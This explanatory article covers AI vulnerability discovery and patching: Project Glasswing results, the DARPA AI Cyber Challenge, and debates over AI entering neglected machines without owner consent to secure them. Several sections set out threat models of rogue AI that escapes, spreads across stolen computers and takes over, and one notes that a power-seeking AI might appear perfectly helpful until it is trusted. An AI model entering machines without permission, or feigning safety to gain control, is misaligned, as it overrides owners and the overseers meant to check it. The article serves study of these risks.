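# Using AI to secure the world's vulnerable computers before attackers reach them

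## What is the idea, and why was it proposed?

Computer security is the work of stopping people from using computers in ways the owners did not permit. Attackers often get in through errors that programmers leave in software or through careless setup by its owners. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have proposed giving AI a large part of the defence. Trustworthy systems would find and repair flaws so fast that a criminal, a hostile state or an AI outside human control would seldom reach a machine it could enter. In the boldest form of the proposal, the defending AI would also break into machines that owners have left open and secure them before anyone else gets in.

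### From flaw to safety

A hypothetical home router, the box that connects a household to the internet, has a settings page with a diagnostic tool. The owner types in an internet address, and the router tests whether it can reach that address. The programmer forgot to make the page ask for a password and check that the input is really an address. As a result, anyone who can reach the page can type an address followed by a command, and the router will run the command.

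This is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. It can remain in the router for years without harm if nobody notices it. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Here it might be perhaps ten lines of code that send the page the right text. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In this case, the maker issues a new version in which the page requires a password and accepts only an address. Security people call a flaw a zero-day when attackers find or use it before a fix is available.

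*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a worm as malicious software that spreads on a network by copying itself from one machine to another. It needs no human help. On the invented router, the exploit would install a small program that searches the internet for other routers of the same model, and each router it captured would join the search. Guan and colleagues give WannaCry as an example of a traditional worm. Traditional worms use vulnerabilities that their makers chose in advance, so patching those vulnerabilities stops them.

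Securing computers against a software flaw takes four steps. Someone has to find the vulnerability. Someone, usually the software's maker, has to write a patch that fixes it without breaking anything else. Someone has to deploy the patch, or install it on the machines that run the software. Finally, someone has to check that the new version is running, that the old exploit now fails, and that no intruder got in earlier and stayed. People easily forget to check for intruders, but a patch does not remove those already inside.

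An honest person who finds a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the software's maintainers and publishing it after allowing time for a fix. Meanwhile, the exposure window remains open. This is the security term for the time during which an attacker can get into a machine through a flaw that someone already knows about. In a made-up example for the router, an attacker discovers the flaw on day 0, and the maker learns of it on day 20 and publishes a patch on day 50. The owner, who has never opened the settings page, installs the patch on day 400. If an AI let the maker find and fix the flaw by day 1, but the owner still took 350 days to install the patch, the window would shrink from 400 days to 351.

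### Two versions of the proposal

The two versions differ in what they do about the remaining 350 days. In the weaker one, AI searches for flaws and repairs them, and owners install the repairs by hand or through automatic updates they have agreed to. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav, who heads the AI security company Irregular, treats it as a real possibility that AI will in the long run audit every line of code continuously and patch vulnerabilities before attackers can turn them into weapons. But Lahav warns against expecting this in the next few years, because AI is currently scaling up offence faster than defence.

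*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes the weaker version as policy for the United States. It calls on the leaders of every organisation to patch what they can, then install AI defences that watch for problems and fix them before an attacker benefits. Large technology companies have the money and the motive to do this for themselves and their users. CSIS wants a coalition of private companies, ideally with a push from the government, to protect the fragile remainder, which includes free and open-source software, small and medium-sized businesses, old networks and industrial control systems. These are also the places where one would expect finished patches to go unused. The plan does not propose that AI enter any machine without permission.

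The stronger version is meant for owners who never install patches. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend even when nobody is watching, looks for machines that are still vulnerable. When it finds the hypothetical router, it gets in through the faulty page, then installs the maker's patch or blocks the page so that attackers can't get in the same way. This is a defensive takeover, which means entering a vulnerable machine without its owner's consent in order to secure it. A program that does this while copying itself from machine to machine is a white worm, but an operator could also secure the routers one at a time from its own servers.

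The defender, like the attacker, needs a working exploit, so the stronger version of the idea requires defenders to hold a large stock of break-in tools. "Secure" could mean two things. The AI might fix the flaw and leave, which protects the router only until someone discovers the next one. Or it might stay as a guard, which would also deal with the next flaw but would leave someone other than the owner in control of the router. Guarding the world's neglected machines this way would create one of the largest concentrations of control over computers ever assembled.

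### Why people worried about AI want it

Ordinary crime is reason enough to secure vulnerable computers such as routers, even without a threat from hostile AI, and AI is making that crime easier. In *The Defender's Window* (2026), OpenAI's Brockman wrote that models can increasingly automate parts of real attacks, which makes it easier to exploit old gaps, from bugs deep in human-written code to forgotten permissions. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the site of the security writer Bruce Schneier, argues that defenders can no longer assume they have time to spare after a vulnerability becomes known. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* adds that attacks on critical infrastructure have stayed limited because states hold back, and that AI may soon enable groups without such restraint to carry out large attacks.

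A rogue AI, one that acts outside human control and against the intentions of those responsible for it, also needs somewhere to run that its developer cannot switch off. Other people's poorly secured machines offer it processors to run on and positions to act from. The router has far too little memory to run a large model, but it can relay an attack, disguise where the attack comes from and open a path to the laptops behind it. A neglected server with good graphics processors could run the model itself.

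Guan and colleagues have built a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine it targets. It uses open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The worm runs these models on machines it has already captured, so its victims supply the computing power for the next round of attacks. Patching a fixed set of flaws, which worked against WannaCry, does not stop a worm that can look for others.

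This kind of growth feeds on itself, and the scenarios that AI-risk writers find most alarming depend on it. In one story in *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives*, each day that humans fail to defeat a group of hostile AI systems gives the group time to break into more computers and add to its total thinking power. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, suggested that free access to the internet could be enough for a misaligned AI to exploit security holes, copy itself until its effective population rivalled humanity's, and then find people to manipulate. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky also argued that AI systems could defeat the combined forces of the whole world if they attacked, leaving aside whether any would want to. These are arguments about what could happen. The worm of Guan and colleagues is evidence that stolen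 machines can power further theft, but not evidence for the later steps in these arguments.

The reason to secure everybody's computers, and not only make one's own AI safe, is that other developers may build dangerous AIs. Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it is not clear how they would prevent others from building rogue ones. Hardening means making machines harder to break into through patches, safer code, stricter permissions or better monitoring. Unlike most other safety measures, it does not depend on a careless developer's cooperation, because it protects the computers that the developer's AI would encounter if it escaped.

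### Where the idea came from

The stronger version came out of a debate about drastic measures. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which argues at length that we should expect catastrophe from advanced AI. People in that debate talk of a "pivotal act", a single action taken with a powerful AI that would stop anyone else from deploying a dangerous one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but saw no need for a pivotal act. He argued that aligned systems could instead gradually use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. By this he meant easy gains, such as paid work that an AI could do or computers that it could steal.

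In the comments, Christiano explained that using up free energy would, for computers, mean making them very hard to hack, either with better defences or, in the worst case, by having an aligned AI quickly compromise any machine that was still vulnerable. The second option is the stronger version of the idea, and Christiano described it only in part of one parenthesis. Christiano offered it as a fallback, in a list that also included better military technology and help with negotiating agreements, and did not say how it would work or who would allow it. It is unclear whether anyone had written the idea down earlier.

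Karnofsky's essay followed on 29 August 2022 and drew heavily on conversations with Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that expects to build transformative AI within a year. Magma faces "action risk", the danger that its own AI turns out to be misaligned, and "inaction risk", the danger that it holds back and somebody less careful goes ahead. One way Magma could use safe AI to reduce inaction risk is "defense/deterrence/hardening". Its systems would be "finding and patching security vulnerabilities that misaligned systems would otherwise exploit", its monitoring tools would help companies and governments notice dangerous behaviour, and its AIs would compete with misaligned ones for money and influence.

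Only the weaker version appears there, and Karnofsky had modest hopes for it. He called it crucial that the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, be at least as powerful in total as the less safe systems others might deploy. Those less safe systems keep improving, so the power required keeps rising. Hardening would give Magma time to build more advanced systems that were still safe, and then the process would repeat. Karnofsky looked to other uses of AI to reduce the danger more decisively.

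Later that year the question came up again between Christiano and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard. Barak argued that AI would make hackers much more capable but would do the same for the people hardening systems against them. Christiano agreed, and went further than one might expect from the more worried of the two: computer security was an unusual field in which the defender might plausibly win even against a much more capable attacker. Christiano added that this was not yet the case, that other parts of society looked harder to protect, and that the plan was frightening but could at least delay trouble. (Whether defenders really do gain more from AI is a dispute of its own.)

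Karnofsky was still promoting the broader hope in 2025, by then as an employee of the AI company Anthropic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that safety measures help even if only some companies adopt them, because several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones. Karnofsky also disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and therefore having a large financial stake in the company. These ties matter when weighing the argument because the proposal gives safety-minded companies a reason to build very powerful AI.

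### What has to be true for it to work

One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link, so defenders must strengthen many links to gain a little safety. Another doubted that aligned systems would ever get to use up the free energy, because doing so might require more trust than people would place in them, or might break laws and norms that a rogue AI would ignore. Together with Karnofsky's requirement about total power, these objections give the weaker version a fairly demanding list of four requirements.

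1. AI has to find the dangerous vulnerabilities before attackers do, in old and obscure software as well as in the famous programs.
2. It has to repair them without breaking anything, and faster than new software brings in new ones.
3. The repairs have to reach the machines, which depends on owners who may not know that they own anything in need of repair.
4. Attackers with AI of their own must not pull ahead. The measure here is the offence-defence balance: how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them.

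A defensive takeover does not have to meet the third condition, because it does not wait for the owner. It must still meet the other three, along with four additional ones.

5. Someone must have the authority to enter other people's machines, and the entries must do less harm than the attacks they prevent.
6. The protective AI has to arrive before the hostile one. That could leave very little time: otto.barten, in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, counts a rapid "blitz" on existing vulnerabilities among the two main ways a hostile AI might take over.
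7. Where it arrives too late, it has to be able to dislodge an AI that already holds the machine and is spreading from it.
8. The protective AI has to be aligned in fact, and its overseers have to deserve the power it gives them. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the failure of the latter the "bad principal problem": if the people an AI obeys want to misuse it, better alignment only makes it a better tool for them. They also warn of a false sense of security about systems that merely seem safe. Karnofsky described in the 2025 interview how that might come about. An AI that wanted power might do best to be perfectly helpful and harmless until people had put it in charge of everything, so a spotless record of guarding routers would not prove that the guard was safe.

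## How well does AI find software flaws before attackers do?

In widely used open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and fix them. By November 2026, Anthropic had found almost 38,000 suspected flaws with its own models, and outside experts had checked about a sixth of them. It is harder to tell how many of the rest are real, how many an attacker could use, and how much of the world's software nobody has searched with AI.

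### How people found flaws before

The oldest way to find flaws is to read the code. A good reviewer understands what a program is meant to do and can notice where it does something else, but good reviewers are scarce and a web browser has millions of lines of code. Static analysis tools scan source code without running it and flag patterns that often go wrong, such as copying data without checking its length. They are fast but raise many false alarms. Fuzzing tests a program without reading its code, by feeding it huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and recording which ones make it crash. According to the Atlantic Council, Google's OSS-Fuzz service has continuously fuzzed important open-source projects since 2016.

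These methods can all miss an error like the one Anthropic (2026) lists for NSS, the code library Firefox uses for encrypted connections. When two computers open such a connection, they agree on optional features called extensions. The programmers had reserved memory for 22 extensions, but there were 23. The last one would be written just past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever the program kept there, and attackers can sometimes use such a write to take control of the machine. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to count the extensions. A static analyser had no obvious reason to flag the number 22, and a fuzzer would have had to happen to generate a connection that used all 23.

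### How an AI agent looks for them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open files and run commands, then reads the results and chooses what to try next. For security work, developers run the model inside a harness, a program that divides up the job. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness that helps the company's model Claude map a body of code, start other agents to scan parts of it, sort their findings and write reports. A companion tool identifies the parts an attacker would most want to reach, so the search can start there.

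On NSS, the work might go like this. The agent maps the library and prioritizes the code that opens connections, because that code handles messages from unknown senders. It finds the limit of 22, counts the extensions defined elsewhere, and suspects that the 23rd will fall outside the reserved memory. It then writes a small program that opens a connection with all 23 and runs it under a memory checker, a tool that halts a program as soon as it writes where it shouldn't. If the checker halts the program at the suspected line, the agent has found a flaw and has a way to trigger it, which programmers call a reproducer. If nothing happens, the agent revises the hypothesis or drops it.

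Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has some 20 billion installations. He thinks little of the publicity around AI and security but rates the new AI tools well above traditional static analysers. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) lists his reasons. AI tools can detect when a comment describes one behaviour but the code does another. They can examine code for machines and settings that the older tools could not check. They also draw on what their models learned in training about other people's libraries and internet protocols, so they can point out where curl misuses a library or breaks a protocol's rules.

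The reproducer matters because a language model can write about imaginary flaws as fluently as real ones. A maintainer, the person who looks after a program's code, may need hours to tell whether a reported flaw is real, but can check by running a reproducer. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, describes a report with a working exploit attached as "basically job done for an engineer". Companies often drop findings that lack proof. Zorz (2026), in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises shelved or closed findings they had not confirmed. After a repair, the maintainer can run the reproducer again to check that it no longer triggers the flaw.

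But a reproducer proves only that the program misbehaves under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show whether an attacker could create those conditions on a real machine, and most of the dispute over AI's results is about this.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces how AI hacking tools developed over about three years. In 2023 hackers used language models mostly for advice. In 2024 and 2025 developers connected the models to tools and trained them to reason at length, and some research prototypes matched junior penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Google's Big Sleep agent found its first zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in real software in late 2024 (HotHardware, *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*), while the US research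 agency DARPA was running its AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws. XBOW, which sells an automated penetration tester, reported success rates as high as 84.62%, though on its own benchmark. A new generation of models appeared around November 2025, and the success rate of one research tool, cochise, rose 16- to 25-fold.

In February 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) then described how the same model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025.

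A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* lists 180 of them as serious, 80 as moderate and 11 as mild. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 flaws across its Firefox versions, compared with a record of 31 the year before. These results are among the most solid for AI flaw-finding, because Mozilla counted the flaws in its own software and then had to fix them. However, they are a poor way to compare the two models, since Mozilla may have searched far more thoroughly with the second model.

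### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, rather than putting it on general sale, to give defenders a head start. It called this Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. These partners search their own systems and mostly keep the details private. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes running totals.

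After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

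By 22 May, Anthropic had run the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Anthropic extrapolated from the 62.4% to estimate that the 6,202 included nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That estimate holds only if the unassessed findings resemble those assessed first.

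Some of these flaws were severe. For example, the model built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The exploit let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, so a criminal could have set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate to customers.

Anthropic had reported only a fraction of its findings to the maintainers who could fix them. It estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the usual 90-day period for repair had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Much of the world's open-source software depends on volunteers, and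 some of them asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The totals for flaws of every severity show the change over the next five months. The May counts of reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a security mailing list post that quotes the company's public dashboard. The later counts come directly from the dashboard.

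| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knows to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of patches grew faster than any other figure in the table, and the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Anthropic notes that many users may not have installed these patches. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

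Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a suspected flaw as any distinct crash or hypothesis that a model produced before anyone checked it. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and found 6,009, or 94.2%, to be "valid". That category includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer sees no reason to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the code. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the model's findings are real, not how often they are new and dangerous.

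### What "verified" means in the figure of 129,000

A November editorial in the Times Leader gives a much larger figure of more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, found through Glasswing between April and July. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and refers to flaws in the partners' own systems. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) specifies 33 partners.

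"Verified" thus appears to mean that a partner accepted the flaws in its own software as real and then reported a total. The 33 organisations may each have distinguished vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs differently. Partners have good reason to be strict, since they must repair the flaws they accept, but outsiders cannot check these flaws as they can check published open-source ones.

Anthropic's own open-source scanning added about 5,500 flaws. More than 33,000 of the combined total, or roughly a quarter, were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because most partners are missing from the survey. Punto Informatico also mentions 9,300 patches, which is about 7% of the total. This isn't a reliable measure of the share defenders have fixed, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according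 to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

### Doubts about the numbers

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked odd, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic also gave few details in February, when it described only three of the 500 flaws it announced. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noticed that none of the three appeared to have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

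Anthropic replies that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, which is the usual reason for coordinated disclosure. Since May it has also published a ledger of hashes of its unreleased reports. These are short fingerprints that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. Once the time allowed for repair ends, Anthropic releases the report, and readers can confirm that it matches the hash. This stops the company from inventing or rewriting a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the findings still hidden are any good.

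The ledger's sharpest critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data for prioritizing vulnerabilities. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629. The same mismatch had appeared in September, and it justifies some of Schneier's unease. The count of 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work. Outsiders can now look up those entries, which addresses part of Schneier's complaint.

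The number of findings Anthropic marks as "duplicate" rose from two in September to over 1,600. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that repeats another of its own findings. The duplicates therefore inflated Anthropic's earlier totals, but they are little evidence for VulnCheck's interpretation that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Garrity (2026) gives better evidence for this concern in an earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Among the flaws in that post that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

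Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. One of his readers replied that nobody could know this without the data that Anthropic was withholding. In a small test in May, somebody with access ran Mythos over curl's 178,000 lines of code, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded, as quoted in Elektroniktidningen, that the excitement had been mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already searched curl for eight to ten months and prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, so Mythos had fewer flaws left to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that AI's ability to exploit flaws had jumped, but that it was unclear how much its ability to find them had improved.

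If Schneier is right, both defenders and attackers would have more tools to choose from, which is not obviously good news for the plan to secure the world's software. Elektroniktidningen's *Svenska projektet får använda förbjudna LLM:en* reported in April that several people at once were sending in AI-written reports within hours of a new software release. A maintainer who receives such a report has to assume that someone hostile may have found the same flaw.

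So far attackers have made little use of the flaws AI finds. VulnCheck knew of real attacks through only two of Anthropic's 442 catalogued flaws. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, who choose targets for access and profit. The figure also cannot include a flaw that an attacker found independently and is secretly using.

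### Worthless reports and nearly worthless ones

Maintainers were receiving AI bug reports long before Glasswing, and their experience was mostly bad. Arapov called the reports of early 2025 appalling. People who didn't understand the code could ask a chatbot for a vulnerability and forward the answer, and maintainers lost time on each made-up flaw. Arapov now rates Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as equal to human reports and sometimes better.

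This improvement encouraged Anthropic to stop checking every report before sending it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws but reviewed only about 6,000. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. In October it opened OSS Scanner, a free service that searches a project's code and sends the model's results unchecked. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) notes that the reports include steps to reproduce each error and, where possible, a proposed fix. They carry no deadline for publication, because some will be wrong.

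After signing up, curl received 45 alleged vulnerabilities in one email early on 5 November. Stenberg (2026) published the results two weeks later in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. In the remaining case, the model had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

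Of the scanner's 45 reports on curl, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, almost exactly the rate that the security firms had measured in May. But a much smaller share counted as vulnerabilities than in an earlier trial of the scanner, in which penetration testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects and rejected one. That trial covered findings that the scanner rated high or critical, whereas it rated 44 of the 45 curl findings low. Curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and as one of the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind, it had few serious flaws left to find.

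Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but much too long, with far too many problems labelled as vulnerabilities. Many described problems that no user had ever run into. If the findings stay this trivial, curl may leave the programme. It had joined because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl.

### What it costs

Microsoft tested an AI tool on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. According to the Times Leader, the tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 on average to verify each suspected flaw. At that rate, the roughly 31,600 findings on Anthropic's dashboard that no outside firm has reviewed would cost about $114,000 to check, a trivial sum for a large technology company. The work would take about 11,600 hours, but many copies of the tool could share it.

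The backlog exists anyway because human judgement is scarce. An automated check, such as the agent's own reproducer, can confirm that a crash happens, but somebody who knows the project still has to decide how serious the crash is and whether the proposed patch is right. In curl, some of the model's patches were almost exactly what the program needed, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open after two weeks, even though the project is unusually well organised.

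AI companies have begun to pay for some of the work of sorting and repairing reported flaws. In March, they and other technology firms gave $12.5 million to help maintainers do this, according to the Atlantic Council. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for using Claude, SecurityWeek reported, though there was no great shortage of the computing time that credits pay for.

### What AI still misses

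Nobody can count the flaws a search missed, but later finds in curl give some indication. Several AI tools had examined it before May, when Mythos found one more vulnerability. By mid-November Anthropic had reported the high-severity flaw and then the five from OSS Scanner, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted 18 vulnerabilities from all sources awaiting publication with the next release. Some of these may be in newer code, but a clean result from one model in one month is still weak evidence that a program is safe.

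The gaps are larger in poorly maintained software. OSS Scanner accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure, and Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Half-abandoned libraries may need the help most, but they don't have such teams.

Firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, is usually closed, meaning that the manufacturer ships a program machines can run but withholds the readable source code. This hinders AI less than it used to. Happe and colleagues note that language models can convert such programs back into source code, and TechInformed lists testing closed programs among Glasswing's planned activities. Getting permission is harder. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed software only where the company is authorised to examine it, whereas a criminal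 with a capable model can buy a router and examine it without permission.

Configuration errors do not appear in published code. A router's software may be flawless, but its owner may have kept the factory password or exposed the settings page to the whole internet. An AI agent could find these errors by testing the router itself, as a penetration tester would. But households, unlike companies, do not hire penetration testers, and an owner who has never looked at the settings page is unlikely to ask for an inspection.

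Design flaws are difficult for another reason. A memory checker halts a program that writes outside its memory, which confirms the error, but nothing crashes when a program does what its designers intended and the design itself is bad. About two thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November were memory errors, the kind for which an automatic test works best. The rest show that the models can also find other kinds of flaw, including the forged certificates in wolfSSL and a complete login bypass in Rocket.Chat, a messaging system for organisations. In both cases the correct behaviour was obvious, since a login is meant to keep strangers out. Stenberg observed in May that AI tools had so far found new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, but no new kinds.

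## Can AI repair the flaws and build software with fewer of them?

AI agents can now write a patch for most flaws in under an hour and for a few dollars. In tests published in the autumn of 2026, the best agents got roughly 60 to 67% of their patches right, and a study of complicated flaws found a much lower rate. The wrong patches are hard to spot because nearly all stop the one attack the agent knew about. Checking a patch therefore often costs more than writing it. This is one reason to build software in which whole kinds of flaw cannot occur.

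### What a good patch has to do

A good patch stops every form of the attack, keeps the program doing everything it should, and adds no new flaw. The hypothetical home router lets its owner name it on the settings page or in a phone app. Both send the name to the same function, which copies it into 32 bytes of memory without checking its length. A longer name overflows that memory, as the 23rd extension could in Firefox's NSS library, and may let an attacker take control of the router. The reproducer sends a 100-letter name through the settings page.

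One possible patch makes the settings page refuse names of more than 30 characters. The reproducer now fails, but the flaw is still there, because an attacker can send the long name through the phone app. The settings page is also still vulnerable. The letter é takes up two bytes in the usual encoding, so a name of 30 é's passes the check but fills 60 bytes. A better patch removes the cause by checking the length in bytes inside the copying function, which every name has to go through.

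An AI system can test a patch in four ways. It can rerun the reproducer, which no longer works against either patch. It can run the project's own tests, which both patches would probably pass, since few programmers write a test for 30 é's. It can give the old and new versions thousands of harmless inputs and compare the outputs, which would expose an overcautious patch that refused any name over ten letters. It can also search for variants of the flaw, by fuzzing with inputs close to the reproducer or by having a second agent attack the repaired program. Only this last test is likely to discover the phone app.

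*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters to search for new ways to attack a patched program. One agent writes an exploit, another writes a patch that blocks it, and the attacker then tries to get into the patched program. The final patch must block every exploit found along the way. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacker got in again after the patch had stopped the original exploit. When tested on attacks that neither agent had seen, the final patches blocked 84.7% of those that the developers' official fix blocks, compared with 78.1% for patches that an agent wrote in one pass.

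They also found attacks that the official fixes had missed. One was against plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A file in an archive could have a name that led out of the target folder, so unpacking it might overwrite something elsewhere on the machine. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path begins with the path of the target folder. But "/tmp/x/target_EVIL" also begins with "/tmp/x/target", so an attacker could still write into a neighbouring folder with a longer name. The check needed a slash after the target folder's name, which the developers added more than nine years later. People write incomplete patches too, so it would be unfair to expect perfect ones from AI.

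Patches can also block inputs that the software should accept. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. A function that produces a range of values crashed on certain mixed inputs because it wrongly treated them as text. PHP's developers corrected the faulty test. A more defensive patch throws an error whenever either input is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one also rejects mixtures of numbers and text that PHP should accept, which would break some working websites.

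### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge, and the results came out in August 2025. For about 143 hours, their systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, most of them modelled on old ones. Under the rules described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis written partly by competitors, each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two. Wrong submissions lowered a team's score because they would waste a maintainer's time.

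According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Each task cost about $152, and the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

Together, the seven systems found 86% of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, missed some flaws that other teams found. The count of 63 comes from a correction in an editor's note on DARPA's results page. DARPA's podcast gives 70, and CyberScoop's figures of 77% found and 61% patched match that count. One sentence on the results page still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but that share is 80%.

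The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, count 25 unplanted flaws and 12 patches. Their later count may include flaws that the organisers had not yet confirmed in August.

*PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition, so passing the automatic tests was not enough to score. In the final scoring, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were acceptable, as were 79% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Two other teams had only 32% and 23% accepted, mostly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs.

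Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to the August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. It wrote 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts who read them judged 20 to be wrong. Some stopped the symptom without fixing the cause, some closed only one path to the flaw, and one stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Running the model cost about $120, and reading the patches took a person-week.

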